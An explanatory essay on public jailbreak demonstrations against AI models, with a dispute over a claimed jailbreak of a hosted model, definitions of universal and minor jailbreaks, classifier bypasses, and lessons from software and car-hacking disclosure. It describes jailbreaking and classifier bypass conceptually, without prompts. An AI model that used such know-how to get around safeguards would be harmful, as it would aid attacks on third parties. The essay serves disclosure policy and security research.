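# Do public jailbreak demonstrations make AI developers safer or just more defensive?

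## What a public jailbreak demonstration is and how flaws get reported

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to give help its developer has tried to block, such as working code for a cyberattack. A public jailbreak demonstration openly shows that a jailbreak works on a named commercial product. The demonstrator may publish the method or only screenshots of the results. These demonstrations often come soon after a release. SC Media reported that within a day of GPT-5's launch in August 2025, at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it, although testers inside and outside OpenAI had already spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model.

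People who work on AI security disagree about how the publicity affects developers. It may push them to repair their safeguards sooner, but it may also lead them to dispute findings and keep researchers quiet.

A case from June 2026 has the usual elements. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Shortly afterwards a pseudonymous hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" it, and posted screenshots in support. Anthropic denied this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A true jailbreak, a spokesperson said, would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company added that some of the posted answers had not come from Fable 5 at all and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The article carries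 no test by a third party, so readers had screenshots from one side and a company's word from the other. (A different bypass, which Amazon researchers found, led to the model's suspension that same week.)

### Jailbreaks and safeguards

Part of that dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to keep a user from getting dangerous help. Developers train the model itself to decline certain requests, and they add other systems around it. One such system is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic maintained that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all such models, while the classifiers kept working. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS),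 defines a jailbreak more broadly, as any wording that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Pliny may well have had a jailbreak by that definition.

Jailbreaks also differ in scope. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests, while a narrow one unblocks only a specific behaviour. Sources use "universal" differently, however. CNAS uses it for a technique that may work across unrelated subjects, while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* applies it to a method that unblocks a wide range of abilities within cybersecurity alone. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, emphasises usefulness. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that carries a user through a harmful task needing many exchanges with the model, which is very different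 from getting it to make one toxic remark.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a further category, the minor jailbreak. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very clearly safe to get through. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, which users experience as over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests within this margin, so someone who demonstrates one publicly has bypassed a safeguard without obtaining anything dangerous.

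Developers also protect some subjects far better than others. Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for the kinds of biological misuse its developer had worked to prevent, and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. A company's report of strong safeguards and a hacker's post about an easy bypass can therefore both be accurate.

### How people report flaws

Anyone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, and people in software security have argued over that decision for more than thirty years. The finder can keep the flaw secret, or report it to the company on the understanding that it will never become public. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details at once, often without warning the company. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The time between the report and publication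 is called the embargo. Some finders sell flaws to brokers or report them through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for such reports. Many companies publish their rules for reporting flaws in a vulnerability disclosure policy.

The institutions behind these practices date from November 1988, when a self-replicating program spread across the early internet. An informal network of users and administrators dealt with it, according to the National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991). A month later the US military research agency, DARPA (1988), announced a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, arguing that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, became a go-between for people who found flaws and the companies whose products had them.

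Some researchers thought this kind of handling was too secretive. Bugtraq, an open mailing list for the details of security flaws, started in 1993. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Rauch (1999), a founder of the company that ran the list, defended it. He argued that the person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, and that attackers may already have used it for months or years. Exploits (working attack code) had also surfaced while companies were still preparing patches. He believed that open discussion taught programmers to avoid whole classes of error, and said that buffer overruns, a common memory fault, had become rare as a result. That was premature, since two years later the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overrun in Microsoft's web server. Rauch conceded that publication gives dangerous code to careless people. He also noted that nobody can observe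 what would have happened if the finder had stayed silent, which has been a problem for the subject ever since.

The security engineer Marcus Ranum complained in 2000, in ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, that full disclosure was raising "armies of script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. Microsoft's Scott Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed the security community for supplying the blueprints for Code Red and other worms that had done billions of dollars of damage, and called on researchers to stop supplying them.

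As a compromise, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that from October 2000 it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). Active attacks or unusually serious threats could move the date. CERT/CC still refused to distribute exploits, because in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, later set a 90-day deadline and kept to it. In January 2015 it released details of a flaw in Microsoft's software before a patch was ready, and within two weeks it did the same with Apple's software (Lemos, 2015, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*). *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) reports that most of the industry has now settled on a deadline of about 90 days. Project Zero allows 30 more days for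 customers to install a patch.

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that companies accept someone else's deadline because they face the threat of full disclosure. He repeated the argument in 2025 in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, writing that coordinated disclosure is a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

Paying researchers can remove the threat that they will publish a flaw. The researcher Evgeny Legerov told Krebs on Security (2010) that a good researcher could earn $5,000 to $10,000 a month from two brokers, which kept quiet about each flaw until the vendor had shipped an update. Many bug bounties now require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids researchers to reveal their findings without the company's consent. The lawyer Kendra Albert, whose 2025 talk Schneier was recommending, argued that such terms undo the original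 bargain, because the company gets its period of confidentiality but the public may never get the disclosure.

### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

All these customs developed around ordinary bugs, where an engineer can usually find the faulty code, rewrite it and confirm that the attack no longer works. Correcting a single line rarely fixes a jailbreak. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples roughly where the boundary between acceptable and forbidden requests lies, and that better data can make the boundary sharper but not exact. Repairs are therefore a matter of degree. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

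People disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme partly because, it says, fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who have both reported jailbreaks to developers, disagree. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they point to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a developer can quickly block a known family of attacks and still be years from removing the weakness behind it.

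A model may also refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, so a screenshot shows only that a technique worked once. The Fable 5 service passed sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. That may be why some of Pliny's screenshots, according to Anthropic, showed another model's answers.

One technique may work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If a finder tells only one developer, the others may remain exposed, but publishing the method may expose them all at once. CERT/CC has long coordinated fixes among vendors affected by the same software flaw, but the NDAs on AI bounties do not clearly allow a finder to warn a second company.

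A software company that issues a patch has to wait for customers to install it, which is the reason for Project Zero's extra 30 days. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, as Anthropic did when it switched Fable 5 off on 12 June and when it brought the model back behind the new classifier on 1 July. This weakens the argument for a long embargo, except for models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can download. Attackers can alter downloaded copies directly, and Davies reports much less progress in protecting them.

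Hosting gives the developer power over researchers too, because testing a hosted model requires an account that the developer can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked companies to protect good-faith research, meaning testing that aims to find and correct flaws and takes care to avoid harm. They asked for a legal safe harbour, which promises that such researchers will not face lawsuits or prosecution, and a technical safe harbour, which promises that they will keep their accounts.

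How serious a jailbreak is depends on what other tools are available. A draft severity scale from Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been very serious then, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### Two meanings of "defensive"

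A developer can become more defensive in a good sense by strengthening its product. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. Both improvements matter because any developer can stop a jailbreak by making its model refuse nearly everything.

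The other meaning is protecting the company, through denial, secrecy, legal threats or over-blocking. None of these proves bad faith. A denial may be correct, as the Log4Shell example suggests. If the posted answer is already in textbooks, the company can fairly say so. But companies usually choose the standard themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports against rubrics they seldom publish, and that admitting a report is serious could hurt their reputations. A denial is therefore more credible when outsiders can check it.

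Over-blocking is the hardest to classify. Anthropic widened Fable 5's safety margin before launch, knowing that it would frustrate users, so no demonstration against that model can have caused it. But Anthropic added a further classifier after the Amazon report. It says that the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that blocking it caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. If that is right, the classifier inconvenienced users without making them much safer.

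### Three claims and how to test them

The oldest claim about publicity is that it makes developers fix flaws faster. Two findings would support it: developers repair publicised jailbreaks sooner than equally serious ones reported privately, and their repairs also stop close variants. Equal repair times would count against it, as would a company blocking only the exact prompt that was publicised. Schneier's remark complicates the comparison between public and private reports. If companies act on private reports because they fear publication, publicity speeds up those repairs too, and the two groups will look alike even though the claim is true. Comparing repairs before and after a disclosure deadline is introduced or withdrawn is a better test.

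A second claim is that publicity distorts priorities. A lurid screenshot spreads further than a technical finding about cyberattacks, so a company might move staff to the screenshot while a worse but less famous jailbreak stays open. Evidence that companies put the most effort into the most severe flaws, regardless of headlines, would count against the claim. Early signs are mixed. Davies found that protection was strongest around biological misuse and that embarrassing outputs were still easy to get elsewhere, which suggests that headlines weren't setting priorities. Yet Anthropic runs a more open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks than for those involving biological or chemical weapons, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute to outside pressure after the June suspension. Researchers' priorities can shift too. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers choosing to study milder attacks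 for fear of repercussions.

The remaining claim is that demonstrations chill research, meaning that researchers leave lawful, useful work undone or unpublished because they fear the consequences. It would gain support if companies responded to demonstrations with account suspensions, legal threats or stricter terms, and researchers then dropped projects they had planned. New reporting channels and a growing number of reports would count against it. Much of the evidence is testimony, because work that nobody began leaves no record. Longpre and colleagues drew their observations from informal discussions among themselves and people they worked with, which show that the fear exists among active researchers but give little indication of how common it is. It is also hard to show that demonstrations cause the chill, because the terms of service that worry researchers apply to someone testing quietly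 as much as to someone posting on X, and a chill that existed before a demonstration cannot be its result.

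## What economic models and patching records say about disclosure

Economists have used the dates of software patches and of the reports that prompt them to study whether publicity makes companies fix their products sooner. They have also built models of why it might. Jailbreaks have no comparable record, so most of the data on this question comes from ordinary software.

### Why a vendor waits

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu (2008) set out the best-known model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In it, a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to keep a reported flaw secret. The vendor knows the deadline and decides when to release a patch. The body tries to minimize the total cost to society, while the vendor considers only its own costs.

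Patching quickly is expensive because the vendor has to take engineers off other work and test the repair in a hurry. If it patches slowly, attackers may find the flaw for themselves and harm the vendor's customers. The vendor bears only part of that harm, through lost sales and a damaged reputation, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw, which raises the customers' daily losses and, with them, the vendor's own losses. The public body cannot order a patch, but it can choose when to publish, and therefore when delay becomes more expensive for the vendor.

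An invented example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that a patch released on day t costs the vendor $900,000 divided by t, or $30,000 on day 30 and $10,000 on day 90. Until the patch comes out, the vendor also loses $100 a day while the flaw is secret and $400 a day once it is public.

If nobody ever publishes, a vendor that waits t days to patch has a total cost of 900/t for the patch plus 0.1t in losses. Waiting one more day cuts the patch cost by about 900/t² and adds 0.1 in losses. The vendor waits until the two are equal, at about day 95, when its total cost is about 19.

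If the finder will publish after 60 days, the vendor patches on day 60, at a total cost of 21. Waiting one more day would save it 0.25, which is more than the 0.1 a day it loses while the flaw is secret but less than the 0.4 a day it would lose after publication.

A 30-day deadline works less well. On day 30, another day's delay still saves the vendor 1, more than the 0.4 it will lose, so it lets the deadline pass. It patches at about day 47, when the saving has fallen to 0.4, and its customers spend 17 days exposed to a public flaw they cannot patch. Instant publication also leads to a patch at about day 47, but customers are exposed for all 47 days.

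| When the finder publishes | Patch comes out | Days public without a patch | Vendor's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 95 | 0 | 19 |
| After 60 days | Day 60 | 0 | 21 |
| After 30 days | Day 47 | 17 | 29 |
| At once | Day 47 | 47 | 38 |

In this example a tighter deadline brings the patch forward only as far as day 47. Anything shorter adds exposure and nothing else.

Society gains more from a deadline when the vendor bears a smaller share of the losses its flaws cause. If the vendor bears half of all losses, the 60-day deadline lowers the combined cost to vendor and customers only slightly, from about 28 to 27. If it bears a tenth, the same deadline lowers the combined cost from about 104 to 75. In both cases, instant publication costs roughly twice as much as permanent secrecy, so these figures support a deadline but not immediate publication.

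Arora, Telang and Xu also showed that giving a vendor more time before a flaw is disclosed does not always lead to a better patch. In another version of their model, some users can protect themselves as soon as they learn of a flaw, for example by switching off the faulty feature. The public body can then set a shorter deadline, although users who cannot protect themselves may be worse off.

A vendor may also try to stop publication altogether. In the invented example, it would pay up to 19 (the difference between 38 and 19) to silence a finder who planned to publish at once, 10 if the finder had promised to wait 30 days, and only 2 if the finder had promised to wait 60. It might spend the money on a bounty with an NDA or on lawyers, since a legal threat is an alternative to a patch. Coordinated disclosure thus gives companies much less reason to fight researchers, provided they can meet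 the deadline.

### Did publicity speed up patches?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested the idea on real flaws, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Disclosure raised the rate at which vendors released patches by 137%, so on any given day, vendors whose unpatched flaw was public released patches at about 2.4 times the rate of vendors whose flaw was still secret. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies.

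Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggest this might reflect the centre's good contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis, so a trusted intermediary, as well as publicity, may speed up repairs.

However, finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish, which makes all such comparisons difficult. A 2016 post on the blog Shape of Code, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, re-plotted the data from a later version of the work, which Arora, Krishnan and colleagues published in *Information Systems Research* in 2010. The post includes a survival curve for flaws from 2001 to 2003, which shows the share still unpatched after each number of days. Public flaws stayed unpatched longer than private ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

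The blogger's explanation is that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first. This could hide a real benefit from publicity. Suppose, using invented figures, that publication cuts the wait for a fix from 30 days to 20 for severe flaws and from 120 days to 100 for minor ones. If 80% of the private flaws are severe but only 20% of the public ones are, the average wait is 48 days for private flaws and 84 for public ones. The raw averages make publicity look harmful even though it shortens the wait for both kinds of flaw.

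Timing can mislead in a similar way. A flaw often starts as a private report and becomes public because the vendor is slow to fix it, as happened automatically under CERT/CC's 45-day rule. An analyst who counts such flaws as public from the start will fill the public group with slow vendors.

The blogger corrected for both problems with a regression that compared flaws of similar severity and treated the private and public periods of a single flaw separately. He or she concluded that patches for private flaws took 35% longer on average, and 63% longer in an updated version. They took about 90% longer for minor flaws and 13% longer for severe ones. The blogger concedes that the model fits the data poorly.

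The post also appears to misinterpret its regression results. It uses a Cox model, in which a positive coefficient means a higher daily rate of patching and therefore a shorter wait. The combined effect of private reporting is positive, but the post interprets this as a longer wait. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source projects are also positive, and both were associated with faster patching in the 2006 study. On the usual reading, then, vendors patched privately reported flaws somewhat sooner, which is consistent with the raw curve. For a flaw of average severity, the effect also changes direction over time, with private reporting associated with faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The re-analysis is too fragile to overturn the finding of Arora and colleagues, but it does not confirm it either.

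### Customers, legislators and shareholders

A patch protects customers only once they install it. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* summarises a study by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. When an exploit was published before the patch, security teams at companies using the software took longer to deal with the flaw, even once a patch existed, and attackers got an average head start of 47 days.

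This does not contradict Arora and colleagues, who measured how fast vendors write patches, because publicity could make vendors write patches faster without making customers install them faster. The Kenna sample also contains only flaws that somebody exploited, so it leaves out any case in which early publication did no harm. The researchers noted that some of the apparent rise in attacks may be a rise in detection, since published exploit code helps antivirus companies recognise an attack.

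Vendors face pressure from legislation as well as publicity. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, combined data from the US National Vulnerability Database, the government's computer emergency team and vendors' own websites, and found that vendors patch faster under legislative pressure. Vendors also fixed flaws that let attackers read or alter data faster than flaws that let them knock a system offline. Privacy rules may partly explain this difference, since they are mainly about leaked data. If so, a regulator could speed up repairs by making vendors bear more of the harm, without any public demonstration.

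Shareholders impose a smaller cost. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*, examined share prices around the days when newspapers and industry sources reported a flaw. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their market value on average. They lost more if the flaw was severe or if no patch was ready when the news came out. This gives vendors a reason to finish a patch before a deadline. Small vendors and those in competitive markets also lost more, so a dominant company may feel less of this pressure. The sample would not include flaws that newspapers and industry sources did not report.

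### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, has the longest public record of what happens when a finder sets a disclosure deadline and keeps to it. Before adopting deadlines, according to Project Zero (2019), its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the disclosure date. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed.

By 29 July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule and had published 95 of them (4.5%) before users could get a patch. Vendors had met the deadline for the rest. Since February 2015, the team had allowed 14 extra days if a vendor committed to shipping a fix in that time. Of the 1,927 flaws in that period, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 during the extension, and the remaining 60 became public without a patch.

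The extension figures are the most informative. Vendors still had 298 flaws open on day 90 and closed 80% of them in the next two weeks. This fits with vendors working to the deadline, as the vendor with the 60-day deadline does in the invented example. It doesn't prove that they were, because the team granted the extension only to vendors that said they were nearly finished.

Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team chose these examples itself and has no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Vendors were also improving their security for other reasons during those years. Still, the change is large, from fixes that often took more than six months to fixes that nearly always took less than four, and a before-and-after comparison of this kind is the best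 test of a deadline.

The record also contains some evidence that deadlines distort vendors' priorities. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. It proposes that more researchers set deadlines, so that vendors would have to rank flaws by their impact and hire enough people to fix them all. This would remove the advantage of any one finder, but it would not help a vendor that cannot hire enough people.

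When a vendor calls a reported flaw invalid or declines to fix it, the team publishes the details and its own assessment of the vendor's reply. The team says this practice has made vendors judge reports more carefully. A vendor can still deny that a flaw matters, but outsiders can check the denial.

In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it would publicly announce a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it (Willis, 2025). It would name the vendor, the product and the deadline but withhold the technical details. The team had argued earlier that such a notice hardly helps attackers, since all complex software has flaws.

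### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Both the model and the 90-day custom assume that a flaw is fairly safe while it stays secret. AI has weakened that assumption, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within four days of each other in November 2026, and both gave this as a reason.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. The team will publish every flaw a set number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The deadline is now 90 days and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team has also dropped the 14-day extension and the 30 days it used to allow for installing a patch. Attackers can now use AI to work backwards from a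 patch to the flaw almost immediately, so Silvanovich argues that keeping the details secret after a patch only gives users a false sense of safety.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the disclosure deadline for flaws that its models find in other people's software. Starting with reports made on 1 January 2027, the deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows 14 more days to a vendor that is making progress, and aims for seven days where attackers are already using the flaw. It does not generally cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic about its own products, so it does not commit the company to the same deadlines for jailbreaks of Claude.

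Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether severe flaws should have shorter deadlines. Anthropic gives less time for serious flaws because they would do more harm if attackers found them. Silvanovich, of Project Zero, argues in effect that severity does not change how likely attackers are to find a flaw, and sets one deadline for all. Project Zero reports only substantial flaws, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The two also differ over what to do after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before it publishes full technical details.

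The invented example helps show when a 30-day deadline makes sense. If attackers become so good at finding secret flaws that the vendor loses 0.4 a day from the beginning, it will patch on day 47 without any deadline. Publication then adds nothing to its losses, so a 30-day deadline is less dangerous, but it doesn't speed up the patch. Suppose instead that AI cuts the cost of a patch to a quarter, to 225/t, while the daily losses stay at 0.1 before publication and 0.4 after. The vendor would still patch on day 47 without a deadline, but the cheaper repair makes a 30-day deadline achievable, and with one it patches on day 30.

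Anthropic argues that models can now help to write fixes, and it includes a proposed patch with its reports where it can, but its own figures suggest that people are still the bottleneck. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. The rest can't all be counted as failures, because many of the reports were recent, and 3,225 of them went out without an independent check and may include false alarms. The share patched is still far below Project Zero's nearly complete record, though Project Zero made far fewer reports, many of them to large companies. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with no sales to lose and no staff to reassign.

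The vendors that Project Zero consulted foresaw two problems with very short deadlines. They might fix flaws that were about to become public before worse ones that were not, and some might decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. The second problem matches the vendor in the example that lets day 30 pass. Silvanovich took both problems seriously enough to shorten the deadline in stages.

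A deadline also has to be believable. VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out in June 2026 that ten of Anthropic's findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit, with 168 more due within a month. In November Anthropic confirmed that serious flaws remained unpublished after their deadlines, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. There are kind reasons to wait, but waiting gives the next vendor reason to doubt its own deadline. In the example with a 60-day deadline, a vendor that has to plan its patch in advance will aim for day 60 only if it thinks the chance of publication is at least one-half. If it puts the chance at a quarter, it will aim for about day 72. Project Zero's new rule leaves much less room for doubt, because publication no longer depends on a judgement about whether the vendor has finished.

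### Where jailbreaks break the model

In the economic model, the vendor can repair a flaw faster only by spending more money. An AI developer can also do it by making its model refuse more requests, and a study that recorded only repair dates would count that as a success. Anyone measuring the effect of publicity on AI models therefore has to count over-blocking against the repair, which none of the software studies had to do. A longer embargo might give the developer time for a more precise repair, but the result about patch quality suggests that extra time does not guarantee a better one.

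In the economic model, losses stop on the day of the patch. But a repaired jailbreak may work again with different wording, and the developer knows this when it decides how much effort to make. If a repair prevents only half of the later losses, the vendor in the invented example gains 0.2 a day instead of 0.4 by patching a flaw that is already public, so it misses the 60-day deadline and patches on day 67. Publicity therefore gives a company less reason to patch quickly when it expects the repair to be partial. Only repeated tests of the same AI model can show whether a repair has lasted.

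Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in whom they harm. A flaw in an operating system harms the vendor's customers, who may switch to another company, whereas a jailbreak that helps with a cyberattack harms the attacker's target, who may never have used the AI model. Paying users suffer little from the jailbreak and may well complain about the repair. An AI developer therefore has a weaker commercial reason to act than a software vendor. Its other reasons are mostly reputation, regulation and its own concern about harm. By the logic of Arora, Telang and Xu, outside pressure is therefore more valuable, because the developer bears so little of the loss. But the amount of pressure depends on how bad a jailbreak looks to journalists and officials, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is.

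In the economic model, publication raises the vendor's losses because it helps attackers. But a jailbreak screenshot that leaves out the method embarrasses the developer while giving an attacker almost nothing, much like the notices in Project Zero's 2025 trial. This seems to offer the pressure of publicity without the danger, though others may never be able to verify the jailbreak. Project Zero eventually publishes the technical details, so anyone can check that the flaw was real, whereas whoever posts a screenshot may never release them.

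Publishing the full method for a jailbreak is riskier than publishing one for a software exploit has usually been. Project Zero defends releasing technical details partly by arguing that its reports normally describe only one part of a longer attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without them. This argument applies less well to jailbreaks that are ordinary text a beginner can copy, though it still has some force for those that need expert judgement at every step. A single disclosure deadline for both kinds would therefore be hard to justify.

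The model also has only one vendor. When a jailbreak works on several companies' products, a disclosure deadline that suits the fastest company leaves the slowest company's users exposed, along with anyone who could be harmed by misuse of its product. CERT/CC arranges common disclosure dates for software flaws, but a common date works only if every company has agreed that the problem is a flaw, and AI developers have not agreed on that for jailbreaks.

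Hosting changes the remaining assumptions, some for the better. Some customers in the Kenna study were slow to install patches, but a developer that runs the model itself doesn't have to wait for customers to do so, so the 47-day head start has little bearing on hosted AI. The developer can also watch for a reported technique in its own traffic. But hosting makes it easier to obstruct researchers. In the invented example, silencing a researcher who had promised to wait 60 days was worth only 2 to the vendor, too little to justify a lawsuit. Closing the researcher's account costs next to nothing and can stop the researcher from checking whether the repair works, though not from publishing what they have already found.

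## Car hacking: a quiet report, a public stunt and a court injunction

Carmakers had much the same argument about publicity a decade before AI developers did. Between 2010 and 2016, researchers hacked cars from several manufacturers. Some didn't name the manufacturer in print, while others demonstrated their attacks with a journalist at the wheel. Four cases are too few for statistics, but dated records from regulators, courts and the companies make it possible to check whether repairs came before or after the publicity.

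### General Motors: five years of quiet

In 2010, computer scientists at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego took control of a 2009 Chevrolet Impala. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, says critics "justifiably" thought early attacks of this kind were unrealistic because they required physical access to the car. The team therefore looked for ways in from outside and found several, including OnStar, the built-in General Motors (GM) service for emergency calls and directions. Team member Karl Koscher described the result as "complete control of the car except steering", according to Business Insider's *It took GM 5 years to fix a vulnerability*.

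SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw* reported that the researchers told both GM and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about the flaw in 2010. They withheld the maker's name and some technical details from the public so that criminals could not easily copy the attack.

In response to the report, GM worked with the phone company Verizon in 2011 to stop OnStar from connecting to any computer outside GM, but the block failed, according to Softpedia's *2009 Chevy Impala owners will be very surprised*. GM sent the cars a complete fix over the air between late 2014 and early 2015, once it had developed the means to do so. The University of Washington's own account, UW CSE's *Wired magazine* (2015), puts the delay at five years and the number of affected vehicles in the millions. NHTSA did not order a recall.

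Koscher said the team kept quiet at first because it thought carmakers could not yet produce a quick fix. After watching GM for almost five years, he came to believe going public was better. He may have been right both times. In 2010 GM had no reliable way to update its cars, so publishing the method would have left drivers exposed for a long time. But the team could have named GM and still withheld the method. Nobody tried that, so the case is stronger evidence that a private report can lead to a very slow repair than that publicity would have led to a faster one.

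### The Jeep on the highway

The American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed in 2013 that a laptop wired into a Ford or a Toyota could operate some of its controls. Carmakers replied that the attacker would have to be inside the car. "We figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely," Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls*. On 21 July 2015 *Wired* reported that the two men had taken over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while the reporter Andy Greenberg drove it along a highway outside St. Louis.

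The manufacturer already knew about the flaw. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, told the regulator in a chronology that a contractor's security test had found it in January 2014. Someone had left a communications port open by mistake, and the car's radio would accept commands through it from anyone. The supplier began work at once. Cars of the 2015 model year had the port closed from July 2014, but owners of older cars waited another year.

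Miller and Valasek reported their first finding to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014, according to the timeline from IOActive (2015), Valasek's employer. In March 2015 they told the company they could send commands to the car's controls and would present the work at two conferences in August. In May they added that an attacker could get in over the mobile phone network. Fiat Chrysler released a patch for the older cars on 16 July.

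The patch came five days before the article, so the article did not cause it, but the August conferences may have. Chrysler had known of the flaw for eighteen months and repaired the remaining cars a few weeks before two researchers were due to describe it on stage. This fits Schneier's argument that private reports work because of the threat of publication. Cole (2015) recalled in *Security Flaw in Uconnect Lets Hackers Remotely Kill Jeep's Engine* that when a motoring journalist asked that week what had prompted the update, Chrysler answered "nothing in particular". The company had, however, already approved letters to owners about the importance of the update.

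Much more happened in the three days after the article. Fiat Chrysler had told NHTSA about the flaw on 15 July, but the regulator did not ask for a formal safety recall until 21 July, the day the article appeared. By 23 July the phone company Sprint had closed the port on its network, which removed the long-range danger for every car at once without any action by owners. Fiat Chrysler filed the recall, covering 1.4 million vehicles, the same day.

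The network block is the best evidence that publicity sped up a repair. Fiat Chrysler had known since May that attackers could use the phone network, and the block took effect two days after the story. But engineers may have started on it before the story, since they finished a trial in one market on 22 July, the day after it ran. The recall has other possible causes too. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) records that the regulator received the researchers' own report on 20 July, a day before the article. Fiat Chrysler was also in trouble with NHTSA over its handling of earlier recalls, and agreed to penalties of up to $105 million a few days later, so it had more reason than most carmakers to do as the regulator asked.

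The recall mattered because the patch was awkward to install. Levin (2015) reported that owners had to load it from a USB stick or visit a dealer, and that carmakers generally could not yet send such updates wirelessly. Under the recall, Fiat Chrysler had to post the sticks to owners and report its progress every quarter. It had dealt with 38% of the cars by late October 2015, 68% by January 2016 and almost 99% by July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). Unlike in the Kenna study of business software, publicity also helped get the patch installed, but it did so through a regulator that could make the company follow up with owners.

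Fiat Chrysler was defensive in both senses. On 23 July the committee that approved the recall also decided that the flaw was not a "defect" under US law. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) said that "no defect has been found", called unauthorised remote manipulation a crime and stressed how much expertise and physical access the researchers had needed. The company also opposed their plan to release code, but it did not sue them, and it set up a team to improve its software development. Claims Journal (2016) reported that NHTSA later closed its inquiry, satisfied that the repairs had worked and that radios from the same supplier in other makers' cars did not appear to share the flaw.

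### Was it a stunt?

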